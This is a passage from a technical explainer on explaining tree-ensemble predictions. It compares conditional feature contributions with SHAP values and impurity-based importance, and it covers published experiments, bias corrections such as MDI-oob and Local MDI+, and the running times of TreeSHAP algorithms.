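Sutera and colleagues tested what happens as K increases by growing forests of 1,000 trees for two problems. They used Extra-Trees, a kind of random forest that trains every tree on the full data and draws the split thresholds at random. In the led problem, the model identifies a digit from the seven segments of an electronic display, each of which is a binary feature. In the digits problem, it identifies a digit from the 64 pixels of a small grayscale image. For each sample, they used CFCs, TreeSHAP and their own local MDI scores to explain the probability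 of the class that the forest predicted.

The three methods gave very similar results for both problems. The correlation between each pair of methods, averaged over the samples, stayed close to 1 for all values of K. CFCs and TreeSHAP agreed with each other more than either did with local MDI, which is unsurprising because only local MDI is based on impurity.

The range between the least and most similar samples did depend on K, so the high average doesn't guarantee agreement on every sample. Sutera and colleagues also took absolute values before computing the correlations, so a pixel with a contribution of +5 under one method and −5 under the other would count as perfect agreement.

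Weyders, whose thesis two members of the same group supervised, gives exact figures. One experiment used Friedman1, a simulated dataset with ten independent continuous features, of which only five affect the outcome. There were 500 samples, with 100 of them reserved for testing. For each test case, Weyders ranked the features by the size of their contributions under each method and computed the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical. The averages for CFCs and SHAP values were:

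| Number of trees | K = 1 | K = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| 500 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

Agreement rose with the number of trees, as expected from the theorem, even though the features were continuous. But total randomness (K = 1) didn't produce the closest agreement in the smaller forests, probably because about half of the splits then use features unrelated to the outcome. Those splits add noise to both sets of attributions, which takes many trees to average out.

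Weyders also compared the five highest-ranked features in forests of 100 trees, using the Jaccard index, which is the number of features two lists share divided by the number of distinct features across both. The average was 0.88 for K = 1 and 0.90 for K = 2. Two lists of five that share four features have an index of 4/6, so an average of 0.90 could mean that the lists differed by one feature in 30% of cases and matched in the rest.

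On Friedman2, a simulated dataset with only four features, the average Spearman correlation between CFCs and SHAP values was 0.96 for forests of 500 trees, both with K = 1 and with all four features considered at each split. The two methods always ranked the same two features highest, though not necessarily in the same order. The comparison used only 20 test cases.

### A comparison on 164 datasets

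Loecher and Qi ran a much broader comparison, training a random forest and an XGBoost model on each of 164 classification datasets from the Penn Machine Learning Benchmark, a public collection. For every feature in every dataset, they computed the correlation between its CFCs and SHAP values across the cases. They found very strong correlations for both types of model, but they report them only as density plots, without averages.

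The plots have a peak at a correlation of 1, which Loecher and Qi attribute to features with little or no importance. For example, a rarely used feature may have only two different contributions in the whole dataset, and any two points lie on a straight line. Loecher and Qi therefore repeated the analysis with only the features that make up 80% of the total importance in each dataset. This removed about half of the features, and the remaining correlations were still strong.

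Loecher and Qi also found similar results for single classification trees, and their early tests on regression trees suggested the same. Since a single tree has nothing to average, the result for single trees suggests that the methods can agree closely without averaging over many trees. It also suggests that CFCs and SHAP values can correlate strongly even when the tree's layout affects how they divide the credit.

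A second experiment tested whether importance scores reflect how useful features are for prediction. Loecher and Qi averaged the attributions into one global score per feature, then drew several thousand random subsets of the features for each dataset and retrained the model on each subset. They then correlated the retrained model's error with the total importance of the features in the subset. A good score should give a strong negative correlation, because leaving out important features should increase the error. CFCs and SHAP values gave almost identical correlations for both random forests and boosted trees, under two measures of error.

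This test is less demanding than it sounds because Loecher and Qi drew the size of each subset at random, from no features to all of them. Larger subsets have a higher total importance and usually a lower error, so even a score that rated all features equally would do fairly well. Comparing subsets of the same size would be a stricter test. In a few datasets the correlation was positive, so models with more of the supposedly important features did worse. Loecher and Qi suspect that the importance scores had overfitted the training data in those cases.

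In *Explainable Scores For Randomized Tree Ensembles*, Lai (2022) describes follow-up work with Loecher on the depth bias in AND functions. The unequal credit that CFCs give in a single tree almost disappeared in an ensemble.

An AND function with interchangeable features is a favorable case, however. In the four-way AND from the previous section, the features are equally good candidates for every split, so small random differences between the training samples decide their order. Each feature is then equally likely to be in each position, and its average CFC is (10 + 20 + 40 + 80)/4 = 37.5, exactly its SHAP value. When one feature is clearly the most useful, it tends to stay near the root, and the differences between CFCs and SHAP values don't cancel in the same way.

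### What a high correlation can hide

In Model B, a correlation would suggest that there is little to worry about. These are the attributions for its four types of patient:

| Symptoms | CFCs (Fever, Cough) | SHAP values (Fever, Cough) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 40, 25 | 30, 35 |
| Cough only | −40, 25 | −30, 15 |
| Fever only | 0, −25 | 10, −35 |
| Neither | 0, −25 | −10, −15 |

If the four types are equally common, the correlation between the two methods is 0.95 for Fever and 0.93 for Cough. Yet the methods differ by 10 points on each symptom for every patient. For patients with both symptoms, who have the highest risk, they also disagree about which symptom matters more. For half of the patients, Fever's CFC is 0, while its SHAP value is 10 or −10.

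A correlation is also unaffected by differences in scale. If a feature's CFCs were always half its SHAP values, or always double, the correlation would be 1. If they were half for one feature and double for another, a case with SHAP values of 10 and 5 would have CFCs of 5 and 10, which reverses the ranking without changing the total. Loecher and Qi's correlations could miss such a reversal because each one covers a single feature.

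Sutera and colleagues avoid this problem by correlating all the features within one case, but that approach makes their results sensitive to features that hardly matter. For example, both methods might give zero to 60 of the 64 pixels in an image, while the other four have SHAP values of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and CFCs of 3, 4, 1 and 2. The correlation is only 0.6 across those four pixels, which are the ones an analyst would look at, but the 60 zeros raise it to 0.93 across the whole image.

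Rank correlations can also be misleading. In a list of ten features, swapping the first with the second, the third with the fourth and so on changes every feature's rank, but the Spearman correlation is still 0.94, slightly higher than the best average in Weyders's experiment with ten features. Conversely, swapping the two least important of four features lowers the correlation to 0.8, although few readers would care about that change.

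The experiments indicate that CFCs and SHAP values are usually correlated, especially in large random forests, and tend to identify the same main features. The experiments don't establish that the two methods give the same explanation for a particular person, which is what matters to a customer asking why a transaction looked like fraud.

### The benchmark of 21 metrics

Lundberg and colleagues' own tests put SHAP values clearly ahead. In 2019, they compared eight explanation methods on three types of model, using data on patients with chronic kidney disease. They scored each method with 21 metrics. Three of these cover running time, local accuracy and consistency. The other 18 hide some of a case's features and record how the model's output or accuracy changes. They combine:

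- two procedures, which keep or remove the highest-ranked features;
- three rankings, by the most positive, most negative or largest absolute attribution;
- three ways to fill in hidden features, with the mean, with values from random training samples or with values estimated from the correlations in the data.

One of these metrics keeps the features with the most positive attributions and fills in the others from random training samples. A higher model output means the explanation method has better identified the features that raise it. For a patient with both symptoms in Model B, CFCs rank Fever first, and keeping only Fever gives an average output of 45. SHAP values rank Cough first, and keeping only Cough gives 50, so they score better here. The actual benchmark kept 11 fractions of the features in turn and averaged the results over 100 test cases and 10 retrained models.

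TreeSHAP performed best overall on the kidney data and on two simulated datasets with 60 features each. Lundberg and colleagues also note that CFCs approximated the SHAP values more closely, and so scored better, as the number of trees increased.

The benchmark tests whether the highest-ranked features actually drive the output, which a correlation doesn't. But it is less informative about the size of the differences, because the main charts rescale each metric so that the worst method is at one end and the best at the other. This makes a small gap look the same as a large one. Lundberg and colleagues assigned the consistency scores according to each method's theoretical guarantees rather than measuring them. CFCs have no consistency guarantee, so they would get the lowest score for it on any model.

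Some of the other metrics are also close to the definition of a SHAP value. When features are independent, filling in the hidden ones from random training samples estimates the same conditional expectation that SHAP values average over orderings. A method built on that expectation has an advantage on these metrics, though the expectation is a reasonable thing to measure. The results are compatible with Loecher and Qi's, since two methods can correlate at 0.95 while one still ranks the top features better than the other.

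### What the user studies tested

Lundberg and colleagues also ran both of the user studies that favor SHAP values. The 2018 study had 34 participants and covered only one prediction of Model A. For the 2019 study, the team recruited 33 English speakers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked them to explain a "sickness score" based on fever, cough and headache.

The four models were AND, OR, exclusive or, and a simple sum. Fever and cough each added 2 points in all of them, and every model except the sum also had an interaction between fever and cough. Headache was always present but never affected the score. For each model, the participants divided the score for three people: one with neither fever nor cough, one with only a cough, and one with both. The most common answer in each of the 12 scenarios became the standard for judging the explanation methods.

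In the AND model, for example, having both symptoms added another 6 points, for a total score of 10. With a person who has neither symptom as the baseline, SHAP values give each symptom 5 points, while CFCs from a tree that tests for fever first give Fever 2 points and Cough 8. The methods based on Shapley values matched the participants' most common answers in all 12 scenarios, while CFCs differed from those answers in several of the scenarios with interactions.

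Only three of the supplement's twelve scenarios show CFCs failing, one each for AND, OR and exclusive or. In four of the others, the person has neither symptom and the score is zero, so there is nothing to divide. In another four, only the cough is present, so it obviously gets all the credit. In the remaining scenario, both symptoms are present but the model is a simple sum, for which both methods give the same answer.

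Fever and cough also have the same role in all four models. The studies are good evidence that people think interchangeable causes should share the credit equally, and CFCs often violate that intuition. The studies don't test how people would divide the credit between causes with different roles, such as a rare symptom and a common one. Using the most common answer as the standard also hides how many people disagreed with it.

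The participants also did not use the explanations for anything. A study of usefulness could test whether people who see SHAP values predict the model's behavior better, or notice its mistakes more often, than people who see CFCs. Someone checking a model for errors needs to know what it computed, whether or not that seems fair. Agreement with intuition could even be a disadvantage if the model has learned something odd and the explanation makes it look sensible.

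### Comparing the methods on a particular model

None of these results can tell an analyst how much the choice matters for a specific model, but the analyst can measure that directly. It takes a sample of cases and both sets of attributions:

```
for each case in the sample:
    c ← the CFCs
    s ← the path-dependent SHAP values
    check that baseline + sum(c) and baseline + sum(s) both equal the prediction
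    record the features for which c and s have opposite signs
    record whether the top three features by absolute value are the same
    moved ← ½ · (|c₁ − s₁| + |c₂ − s₂| + … + |c_M − s_M|)
report how often signs and top features differ
report the median, 95th percentile and maximum of moved
```

The last quantity is the amount of credit that would have to move between features to turn one explanation into the other. Both sets of attributions have the same total, so any credit some features gain, others must lose. Halving the sum of the absolute differences therefore avoids counting each point twice. In Model B, the result is 10 points for every type of patient. Ten points may be trivial if predictions vary by thousands, but not if a doctor acts on differences of five.

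Both sets of attributions must explain the same output, such as the log-odds for one class. SHAP's `feature_perturbation` option sets the rule for unknown features and defaults to `auto`. Setting it to `tree_path_dependent` isolates the effect of averaging over orderings as far as possible.

Opposite signs deserve attention only if both values are large enough to matter. In a model that predicts house prices, the disagreement is negligible if a feature contributes 3 dollars under one method and −2 dollars under the other. Before looking at the results, the analyst should choose a minimum size, such as the smallest contribution that would appear in a report, and the number of top features to compare. If customers receive two reasons for a decision, the comparison should cover the top two features and their order.

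A random sample of held-out cases shows how often the methods disagree in normal use. If 300 random cases contain no serious disagreement, the true rate is probably below 1%, since a rate of 1% would produce at least one such case about 95% of the time. Rare but important groups need separate samples, because a random sample may contain very few of them. Cases near a decision threshold are also worth checking separately if people are likely to appeal them.

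The cases where the two methods disagree most are usually the most informative. An analyst can check which features gain credit and which lose it when switching from one method to the other. If the same pair keeps appearing, that suggests a strong interaction between two features that the trees usually split on in the same order. SHAP interaction values can confirm the interaction. Correlated features can also cause a large gap, and then neither method's values are automatically right.

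The difference between the two methods can also be compared with how much SHAP values change when the model is retrained with a different random seed, although retraining will change the predictions slightly too. If the SHAP values differ more between the original and retrained models than they differ from the CFCs within one model, random variation in training affects the explanation more than the choice of method does.

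## Adding contributions up into global importance

Analysts who want one importance score per feature for a whole model usually average the feature's absolute contributions over a dataset. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) gives the formula for SHAP values, and it works the same way for CFCs:

importance of feature i = (1/N) · [|φᵢ(x₁)| + |φᵢ(x₂)| + … + |φᵢ(x_N)|]

Without the absolute values, the contributions would cancel. Each parent's value is the average of its children's, so on the samples that set the node values, every feature's mean CFC in a tree is zero, however much the tree relies on that feature.

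In a forest, the analyst should average over the trees before taking absolute values. For the iris plant whose petal length contributes −3/7 in one tree and +3/7 in the other, this gives 0, whereas taking absolute values first gives 3/7. Loecher's formula for global importance equates the two calculations, but they are equal only if a feature's contributions to a case have the same sign in every tree.

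### MDI as a weighted average of CFCs

Mean decrease in impurity (MDI), the default importance score in most random forest software, looks like a different kind of measure. It adds up impurity reductions, weighting each split by the share of training samples that reach it. For a numerical outcome, the impurity is the variance of the outcomes in a node. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, proved that a feature's MDI in a tree is the average of its CFC times the actual outcome y over the tree's own training sample:

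MDI of feature i = (1/N) · [CFCᵢ(x₁) · y₁ + … + CFCᵢ(x_N) · y_N]

It is enough to check this for one split. Suppose a node with value v sends n_L of its n samples to a left child with value v_L, and n_R to a right child with value v_R. The squared error in a node is the sum of its squared outcomes minus n·v². Splitting the node doesn't change the squared outcomes, so the error falls by

n_L·v_L² + n_R·v_R² − n·v²

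Now multiply each sample's change in node value by its outcome. The outcomes in the left child add up to n_L·v_L and those in the right child to n_R·v_R, so the total is

(v_L − v) · n_L·v_L + (v_R − v) · n_R·v_R = n_L·v_L² + n_R·v_R² − v · (n_L·v_L + n_R·v_R)

The last bracket equals n·v because v is the weighted average of the two child values, so the two expressions are identical. Dividing by N and summing over the splits on a feature gives the formula.

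We can check the formula on Model A, the fever and cough tree. With one patient for each combination of symptoms, the outcomes are 0, 0, 0 and 80, and their variance is 1,200. Splitting on Fever leaves a variance of 0 in one branch and 1,600 in the other, an average of 800, so Fever's MDI is 400. Splitting on Cough removes the remaining 800, which is Cough's MDI. Only one patient has a nonzero outcome, so the formula gives 20 × 80 / 4 = 400 for Fever and 40 × 80 / 4 = 800 for Cough, the same values.

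| Global score for Model A | Fever | Cough |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CFC | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute CFC | 20 | 20 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 20 | 20 |
| Mean of CFC × outcome (MDI) | 400 | 800 |
| Mean of SHAP value × outcome | 600 | 600 |

The mean absolute CFCs don't show the unequal credit given to Cough and Fever. Cough gets 40 or −40 when the patient has a fever and 0 otherwise, while Fever always gets 20 or −20, so the mean absolute CFC is 20 for both.

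The identity still holds for classification because, as Li and colleagues show, the Gini index, a common impurity measure, equals the variance of the class labels when each class has its own 0-or-1 column. With two classes coded 0 and 1, the cases coded 0 drop out of the formula, and Loecher notes that MDI then amounts to averaging the CFCs of only the cases coded 1.

Because the mean CFC is zero, the average product of a feature's contributions and the outcome equals their covariance. MDI therefore depends on how the contributions vary with the actual outcomes, while the mean absolute CFC depends only on the size of the contributions.

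### When MDI is a Shapley value

If half of the trees for Model A tested for cough first, those trees would give Fever 800 and Cough 400, and each feature would average 600 across all the trees. This equal split fits the theorem from Sutera and colleagues that the MDI scores from infinitely many totally randomized trees are Shapley values. The theorem's value function is the mutual information between the outcome and the known features, which is how much knowing those features reduces uncertainty about the outcome.

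In Model A, both symptoms together provide 0.81 bits of information about the outcome, and either one alone provides 0.31. The first symptom in an ordering therefore gets 0.31 and the second gets 0.50. Averaging over the two orderings gives each symptom a Shapley value of about 0.41.

The theorem requires a categorical outcome and entropy as the impurity measure, besides unlimited data and a separate branch for every value of each categorical feature. Sutera and colleagues say that the main results extend to other impurity measures and to regression. Under the theorem's conditions, a feature's MDI is zero exactly when the feature adds no information about the outcome, whichever other features you already know.

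With unlimited data, the MDI scores of ordinary forests still add up to the total mutual information if the trees are fully grown, and irrelevant features still get zero. But symmetry and consistency can fail, and a relevant feature can get zero if the trees always split on a better candidate instead. Only a feature with information that no other feature provides is sure to get a positive score.

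Sutera and colleagues observed this masking in their forests for the seven-segment digit display. As the trees considered more candidates per split, two segments gained importance and the others lost it. Global TreeSHAP scores shifted in the same way, because averaging over orderings after training can't restore splits that the trees never made. In boosted models, *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* reports that the mean absolute SHAP values of correlated features are unstable. Importance tends to concentrate on whichever feature the early splits used, and that feature can change when the model is retrained with other settings.

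### Importance for a meaningless feature

With limited data, irrelevant features no longer get zero importance. Loecher trained a forest of 100 trees to predict who survived the sinking of the *Titanic* from age, sex, ticket class and passenger ID. The ID is just a number in the dataset, yet its absolute CFCs added up to a sizeable importance, and so did its SHAP values. Shuffling the IDs made little difference. Permutation importance correctly showed the ID to be useless.

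The problem also affects explanations of single predictions. In *Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests*, Loecher (2023) gives the SHAP values for the passenger with ID 42. The ID has the second-largest effect on the predicted chance of survival, and ticket class comes a distant fourth.

Loecher's earlier paper describes this as a violation of missingness, but that property applies only to features that never change the value function. This forest splits on the ID, so a nonzero SHAP value correctly describes the model. The 2023 paper acknowledges that the "bias" is a true effect when the aim is to understand the model. The scores are misleading only if a reader takes them as evidence about what determined survival.

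Li and colleagues designed a simulation to test how well importance scores separate relevant features from noise. It has 50 independent features. The first has 2 possible values, the second has 3, and so on up to 51. Five features, chosen at random from the first ten, affect the outcome. Loecher's version uses 1,000 samples and forests of 100 fully grown trees, with results averaged over 100 repetitions. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen relevant feature scores higher than a randomly chosen irrelevant one, so guessing would give 0.5.

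| Importance score | AUC |
|---|---|
| MDI | 0.10 |
| SHAP, training samples of each tree only | 0.56 |
| Permutation importance | 0.65 |
| SHAP, all samples | 0.66 |
| SHAP, out-of-bag samples only | 0.73 |
| Best corrected impurity score | 0.92 |

MDI does far worse than guessing because the relevant features have few possible values and most of the noise features have many. SHAP values do much better but still get about a third of the pairs wrong.

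Neither Loecher nor Li and colleagues report an AUC for mean absolute CFCs. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) provides some evidence from a comparison of several methods on small synthetic datasets. The CFCs, computed with *treeinterpreter*, were the most affected by noise.

### Growing and scoring trees on the same data

Suppose a deep node in the *Titanic* forest contains two passengers, one who died (0) and one who survived (1). Their IDs differ, so a split on the ID can separate them. The split changes the node value from 0.5 to 0 for the passenger who died and to 1 for the one who survived, so the ID gets contributions of −0.5 and 0.5. The split works only by chance, but we can't detect that from the training sample, because the algorithm chose the split to fit those same passengers.

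Averaging over the forest doesn't remove this error for training cases, because splits like this one push the prediction toward 1 in every tree that trained on the survivor.

Features with many values offer more possible splits, so they are more likely to fit the data by chance. Li and Melikechi (2026) prove in *Just add noise* that when no feature is related to the outcome, the probability that the first split uses a continuous feature rather than a categorical one approaches 1 as the sample grows.

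MDI can also distort real effects. Let the outcome be X + Z + noise, where X is continuous, Z has two values, and all three parts are independent with a variance of 1. A fully grown tree reduces the impurity to zero, so the MDI scores must add up to the total variance of 3. Z can be used only once on a path and gets 1, its true share. X gets the remaining 2, which is its own variance plus that of the noise.

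To correct this, Li and Melikechi add a tiny random number to each value of the categorical features before training, so that every feature offers the same number of splits. In the example, X and Z then get 1.5 each. In one of their simulations, this raised a forest's AUC from 0.80 to 0.94, and prediction error stayed almost the same in tests on 51 datasets. The method spreads the credit for noise more evenly but doesn't remove it, so irrelevant features still get positive scores.

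Small leaves make the problem worse. Li and colleagues prove that the expected total MDI of all noise features is at most

C · d · log(n·p) / m

where d is the maximum depth, m is the minimum number of samples in a leaf, n is the number of samples, p is the number of features and C is a constant. The proof assumes that the noise features are independent of each other and of the relevant features. In their version of the 50-feature simulation, raising the minimum leaf size from 1 to 100 increased the AUC from 0.12 to 0.63 for MDI and from 0.55 to 0.68 for SHAP.

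### Out-of-bag samples and weighting by the outcome

A natural remedy is to compute the contributions only on out-of-bag samples, as Welling and colleagues do for training cases. This isn't enough if the score uses absolute values. Suppose new passengers reach the two-passenger node, half of them go each way, and their survival has nothing to do with their ID. Each still gets a contribution of −0.5 or 0.5 for the ID:

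| Score for the ID at this node | Training passengers | New passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute contribution | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean of contribution × outcome | 0.25 | 0 on average |

Weighting by the outcome works on new passengers because those with positive contributions are no more likely to survive than those with negative ones. On the training passengers it just gives the MDI, including the lucky fit. Li and colleagues therefore combine both steps in a score called MDI-oob:

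```
for each tree:
    for each of its out-of-bag samples:
        compute the CFCs in this tree
        multiply each CFC by the sample's actual outcome
    average the products for each feature
average each feature's result over the trees
```

The calculation takes about as long as predicting the out-of-bag samples. CFCs don't average exactly to zero on these samples, so adding a constant to every outcome can change the scores. Subtracting the mean outcome first avoids this.

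With fully grown trees, MDI-oob had an AUC of 0.76 in the classification version of the simulation, compared with 0.12 for MDI and 0.55 for SHAP. In the regression version, where the noise had 100 times the variance of the signal, MDI-oob's AUC was 0.52, little better than guessing but higher than SHAP's 0.33.

Li and colleagues also used real measurements from the fruit fly genome, with simulated outcomes. For classification with fully grown trees, the scores were 0.87 for MDI-oob, 0.82 for SHAP and 0.60 for MDI. With at least 100 samples per leaf, they rose to 0.94, 0.91 and 0.88, so the correction matters much less in shallow trees.

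Loecher applied the same weighting to SHAP values. In the *Titanic* forest, restricting them to out-of-bag samples didn't remove the ID's importance, but multiplying them by the outcome as well did. So the remedy works with either CFCs or SHAP values.

Another approach keeps the MDI formula but recomputes each node's impurity from out-of-bag samples. Without a further correction, it fails, with an AUC of 0.28 in Loecher's simulation. Splitting samples into two groups and measuring variance around each group's own mean can't increase the average variance, so even a useless split appears to help a little. Loecher shows that the expected false gain is largest in small nodes. Multiplying each node's impurity by n/(n − 1), the usual correction for estimating a variance from a sample, raises the AUC to 0.66.

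The best score in the table compares the two kinds of samples directly. For two classes, let p_in be the share of positive cases among a node's training samples and p_oob the share among its out-of-bag samples. The impurity is then

p_in · (1 − p_oob) + p_oob · (1 − p_in)

This is the probability that a random training sample and a random out-of-bag sample from the node belong to different classes. A split that separates the classes only by chance makes the training samples purer but doesn't make them match the out-of-bag samples any better, so on average it adds nothing to the feature's importance. The AUC is 0.78 with this formula and 0.92 with the n/(n − 1) correction.

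### Shrinking SHAP values

These corrections produce only global scores. Loecher's 2023 method also adjusts the SHAP values of individual cases:

1. For each case, average its SHAP values over the trees that trained on it, and separately over the trees for which it was out-of-bag.
2. For each feature, fit a line that predicts the out-of-bag values from the training values. Call its slope β.
3. Multiply the feature's training values by β.

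The training and out-of-bag values agree for a relevant feature, which makes β large, but are almost unrelated for a noise feature, which leaves β close to zero. In a simulation with one relevant feature out of five, the training values explained 91% of the variance in the out-of-bag values for the relevant feature and at most 5% for the others. For models without out-of-bag samples, Loecher suggests splitting the data in half, training a model on each half and comparing their SHAP values on the same cases.

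Averaging the absolute shrunken values gave an AUC of 0.89 in the 50-feature simulation, the best result in the 2023 paper. However, the paper's table leaves out the corrected impurity score that had reached 0.92.

The shrunken values no longer add up to the prediction minus the baseline. To restore local accuracy, Loecher multiplies all of a case's values by the same factor, the original total divided by the shrunken total. For passenger 42 this leaves the ID with a tiny contribution and the prediction unchanged.

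In other cases, the rescaling can give a relevant feature the wrong sign. Suppose a relevant feature has a SHAP value of 3 and a β of 1, and a noise feature has a SHAP value of −6 and a β of 0.1. The original total is −3 and the shrunken total is 3 − 0.6 = 2.4, so the factor is −1.25 and the relevant feature ends up with −3.75. Each rescaled value also depends on the other features' values, so consistency can fail, although Loecher says the method preserves it. Without the rescaling, the shrunken values are safer for ranking features but don't explain the full prediction.

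*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original SHAP values and adds a range around each one. The range shows how far the SHAP values could move if the training data included a few extra samples of unknown class. One extra sample could lower a leaf's predicted probability from 1 to 0.5 if the leaf holds a single case, but only from 0.333 to 0.328 if it holds 60 cases, 20 of them positive. Contributions that depend on tiny leaves therefore tend to get wide ranges, which helps identify features like the passenger ID.

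### Local MDI+

*Local MDI+* (Liang, Rewolinski and colleagues, 2025) goes further and refits the values inside each tree. The method treats a decision tree as a linear regression with one column for each split. The column is positive for samples that go left, negative for samples that go right and zero for samples that never reach the split. With suitable scaling, an ordinary regression of the training outcomes on these columns reproduces the tree's predictions. Each column's contribution to a prediction is the change in node value at that split, so a feature's CFC is the sum of its columns' contributions.

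Local MDI+ changes this regression in three ways:

- it uses the out-of-bag samples as well as the training samples;
- it adds the original values of the features, so that a smooth trend doesn't have to be built from many small steps;
- it penalizes large coefficients, which shrinks the effect of splits that fit only a few samples.

A feature's score for a case is the sum of its columns, each multiplied by its coefficient, averaged over the trees. The scores no longer add up to the forest's prediction, because the new coefficients replace the forest's own node values.

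Liang and colleagues tested the method on six regression and six classification datasets. For each training case, they kept only the highest-ranked features and replaced the rest with their averages. They then trained a new forest on the altered data and measured its accuracy on unaltered test cases. The competitors were TreeSHAP, LIME (which fits a simple linear model to predictions for random variations of a case) and Local MDI, the path-based impurity score from Sutera and colleagues. These are the average ranks over the 12 datasets, where 1 is best:

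| Method | Top 10% of features kept | Top 40% kept |
|---|---|---|
| Local MDI+ | 1.25 | 1.08 |
| LIME | 2.17 | 2.33 |
| TreeSHAP | 2.83 | 3.08 |
| Local MDI | 3.75 | 3.50 |

Local MDI+ also gave the most stable rankings when Liang and colleagues retrained the forests with different random seeds. In a simulation where relevant features were strongly correlated with irrelevant ones, it was the only method that kept ranking the relevant features highest.

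The experiment that removes the three changes seems to include ordinary CFCs, though they aren't among the named competitors. The method should reduce to CFCs when all three changes are removed. Against the same three competitors, that version had an average rank of 2.50 with 10% of the features kept and 2.00 with 20%, where 2.5 is the middle of the range. Adding the out-of-bag samples improved these ranks to 1.67 and 1.83. Most of the gain in stability came from adding the original feature values.

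The design of the main test may exaggerate some differences, because the new forests learn from altered cases and then predict unaltered ones. On the full version of one dataset, keeping TreeSHAP's top 10% of features gave an R² of −0.19, which is worse than always predicting the mean, while keeping Local MDI+'s top 10% gave 0.72. Part of that gap could come from the mismatch between training and test data rather than from poor feature rankings. The test also rewards methods for finding features that predict the outcome, so a method that accurately reported a forest's reliance on a passenger ID would score lower.

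## Choosing a method, running it and reporting it

Speed has been the main practical reason to use CFCs instead of SHAP values. Computing the CFCs of one case requires visiting only the nodes on its path through each tree, while path-dependent TreeSHAP visits every leaf of every tree. For a model with 100 trees of depth 6 and 64 leaves per tree, CFCs require calculating 600 changes in node value, while TreeSHAP requires up to 230,400 steps (6,400 leaves × 6²).

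CFCs can be even faster to compute, because every case that reaches a given leaf has the same CFCs in that tree. A program can store them once per leaf and look them up afterwards. This doesn't generally work for SHAP values. In Model A, the fever and cough tree, all patients without a fever reach the same leaf and have the same CFCs, but their SHAP values depend on whether they cough.

### Measured running times

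Yang (2021), in *Fast TreeSHAP*, timed the original TreeSHAP and two faster versions on random forests of 100 trees. These are the seconds each version took to explain 10,000 cases from a census dataset on one processor core:

| Maximum depth | Original TreeSHAP | Fast TreeSHAP v1 | Fast TreeSHAP v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 61 | 44 | 27 |
| 12 | 480 | 334 | 161 |
| 16 | 1,806 | 1,225 | 828 |

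At depth 16 the original algorithm needed 0.18 seconds per case, so a million cases would take about 50 hours. Yang also reports that 20 million cases with a forest of 400 trees of depth 12 could take 15 hours even on a server with 100 cores.

Version 1 saves time at each leaf by skipping sets that include a feature whose tests the case fails, since those sets contribute nothing there. Version 2 also calculates the totals for every set of features on a path before it explains any case. This preparation took 269 of the 828 seconds at depth 16, but an analyst who explains new cases every week has to do it only once.

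WOODELF, the 2025 algorithm in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, does more preparation. For each leaf, it records whether a case passes each test on the path to that leaf, as a string of ones and zeros. Cases with the same string get the same contribution from that leaf, so the program calculates each contribution once and then looks it up. The same method covers interventional SHAP, which the paper calls background SHAP, except that the program counts the strings in the background dataset instead of estimating their frequencies from the tree's cover.

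The largest test explained an XGBoost model's predictions for 3.0 million network connections. The model had 100 trees of depth 6, and the interventional version used 4.9 million background rows.

| Algorithm | Path-dependent SHAP | Interventional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP package | 51 minutes | 8 years (estimate) |
| Best earlier algorithm without a graphics processor | 6.2 minutes | 44 minutes |
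| WOODELF | 96 seconds | 162 seconds |
| WOODELF on a graphics processor | 3.3 seconds | 16 seconds |

*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) sped up the path-dependent version without large tables. Suppose each of the other features is known with probability p, independently of the rest. Averaging a feature's expected marginal contribution over all values of p from 0 to 1 gives its Shapley value. In the three-symptom tree, where only patients with fever, cough and rash have a risk of 80, Fever's expected contribution at a given p is 80 × 1/2 × ((1 + p)/2)². The squared term averages 7/12, so Fever gets 23.3 points, the same as with separate totals for each subset size.

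A program can find this average from only a few values of p. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard rule for averaging a smooth curve from a few well-chosen points, gives the exact answer here with two. Wettenstein and colleagues always use eight, which is exact if no path tests more than 16 different features. In their experiments, eight points reached the limit of the computer's precision even in very deep trees. On 12 XGBoost models, their algorithm was between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on ordinary processors.

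Yang and *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* compare SHAP algorithms only with one another, so the remaining speed advantage of CFCs has to be estimated by counting steps. This advantage rarely matters for shallow boosted models. WOODELF processes about 31,000 cases per second without a graphics processor, so 20 million cases would take about 11 minutes.

The difference in computation is still large for deep trees. One of the models that Wettenstein and colleagues tested has 1,000 trees with a maximum depth of 16 and an average of 3,703 leaves. Their algorithm visits about 7,400 nodes per tree, while a decision path has at most 16 splits. WOODELF doesn't solve this problem, because its preparation grows at least in proportion to 3^D for trees of depth D, which is 729 at depth 6 and about 43 million at depth 16.

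CFCs lose their speed advantage over interventional SHAP values in oblivious trees, which apply the same test at every node of a level. All cases that reach the same leaf have the same result on every test in the tree, so they also have the same interventional SHAP values. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* gives an algorithm that calculates these values once per leaf. Explaining a new case then takes one pass down each tree, as it does for CFCs.

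### Numerical errors and feature rankings

Some fast algorithms lose precision. *TreeGrad-Ranker* reports that the numerical error of Linear TreeShap (2022) can be 10¹⁵ times that of the paper's own algorithm, TreeGrad-Shap. Linear TreeShap inverts a matrix that can magnify rounding errors by a factor of more than 100,000 at depth 20. TreeGrad-Shap avoids the matrix by averaging over p. Wettenstein and colleagues describe their algorithm as algebraically equivalent to TreeGrad-Shap for single features. CFCs don't have this problem because they need only addition and subtraction.

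*TreeGrad-Ranker* also argues that Shapley values are unreliable for ranking features. By its definition, a good ranking separates the features into two sets, so that the output is high when only the first set is known and low when only the second is known. The paper proves that for any attribution method that is linear in the value function, and any model with more than three features, there are two candidate sets that the attributions can compare no better than chance. With M features, the value function has 2^M values but there are only M attributions, so they lose some of the information.

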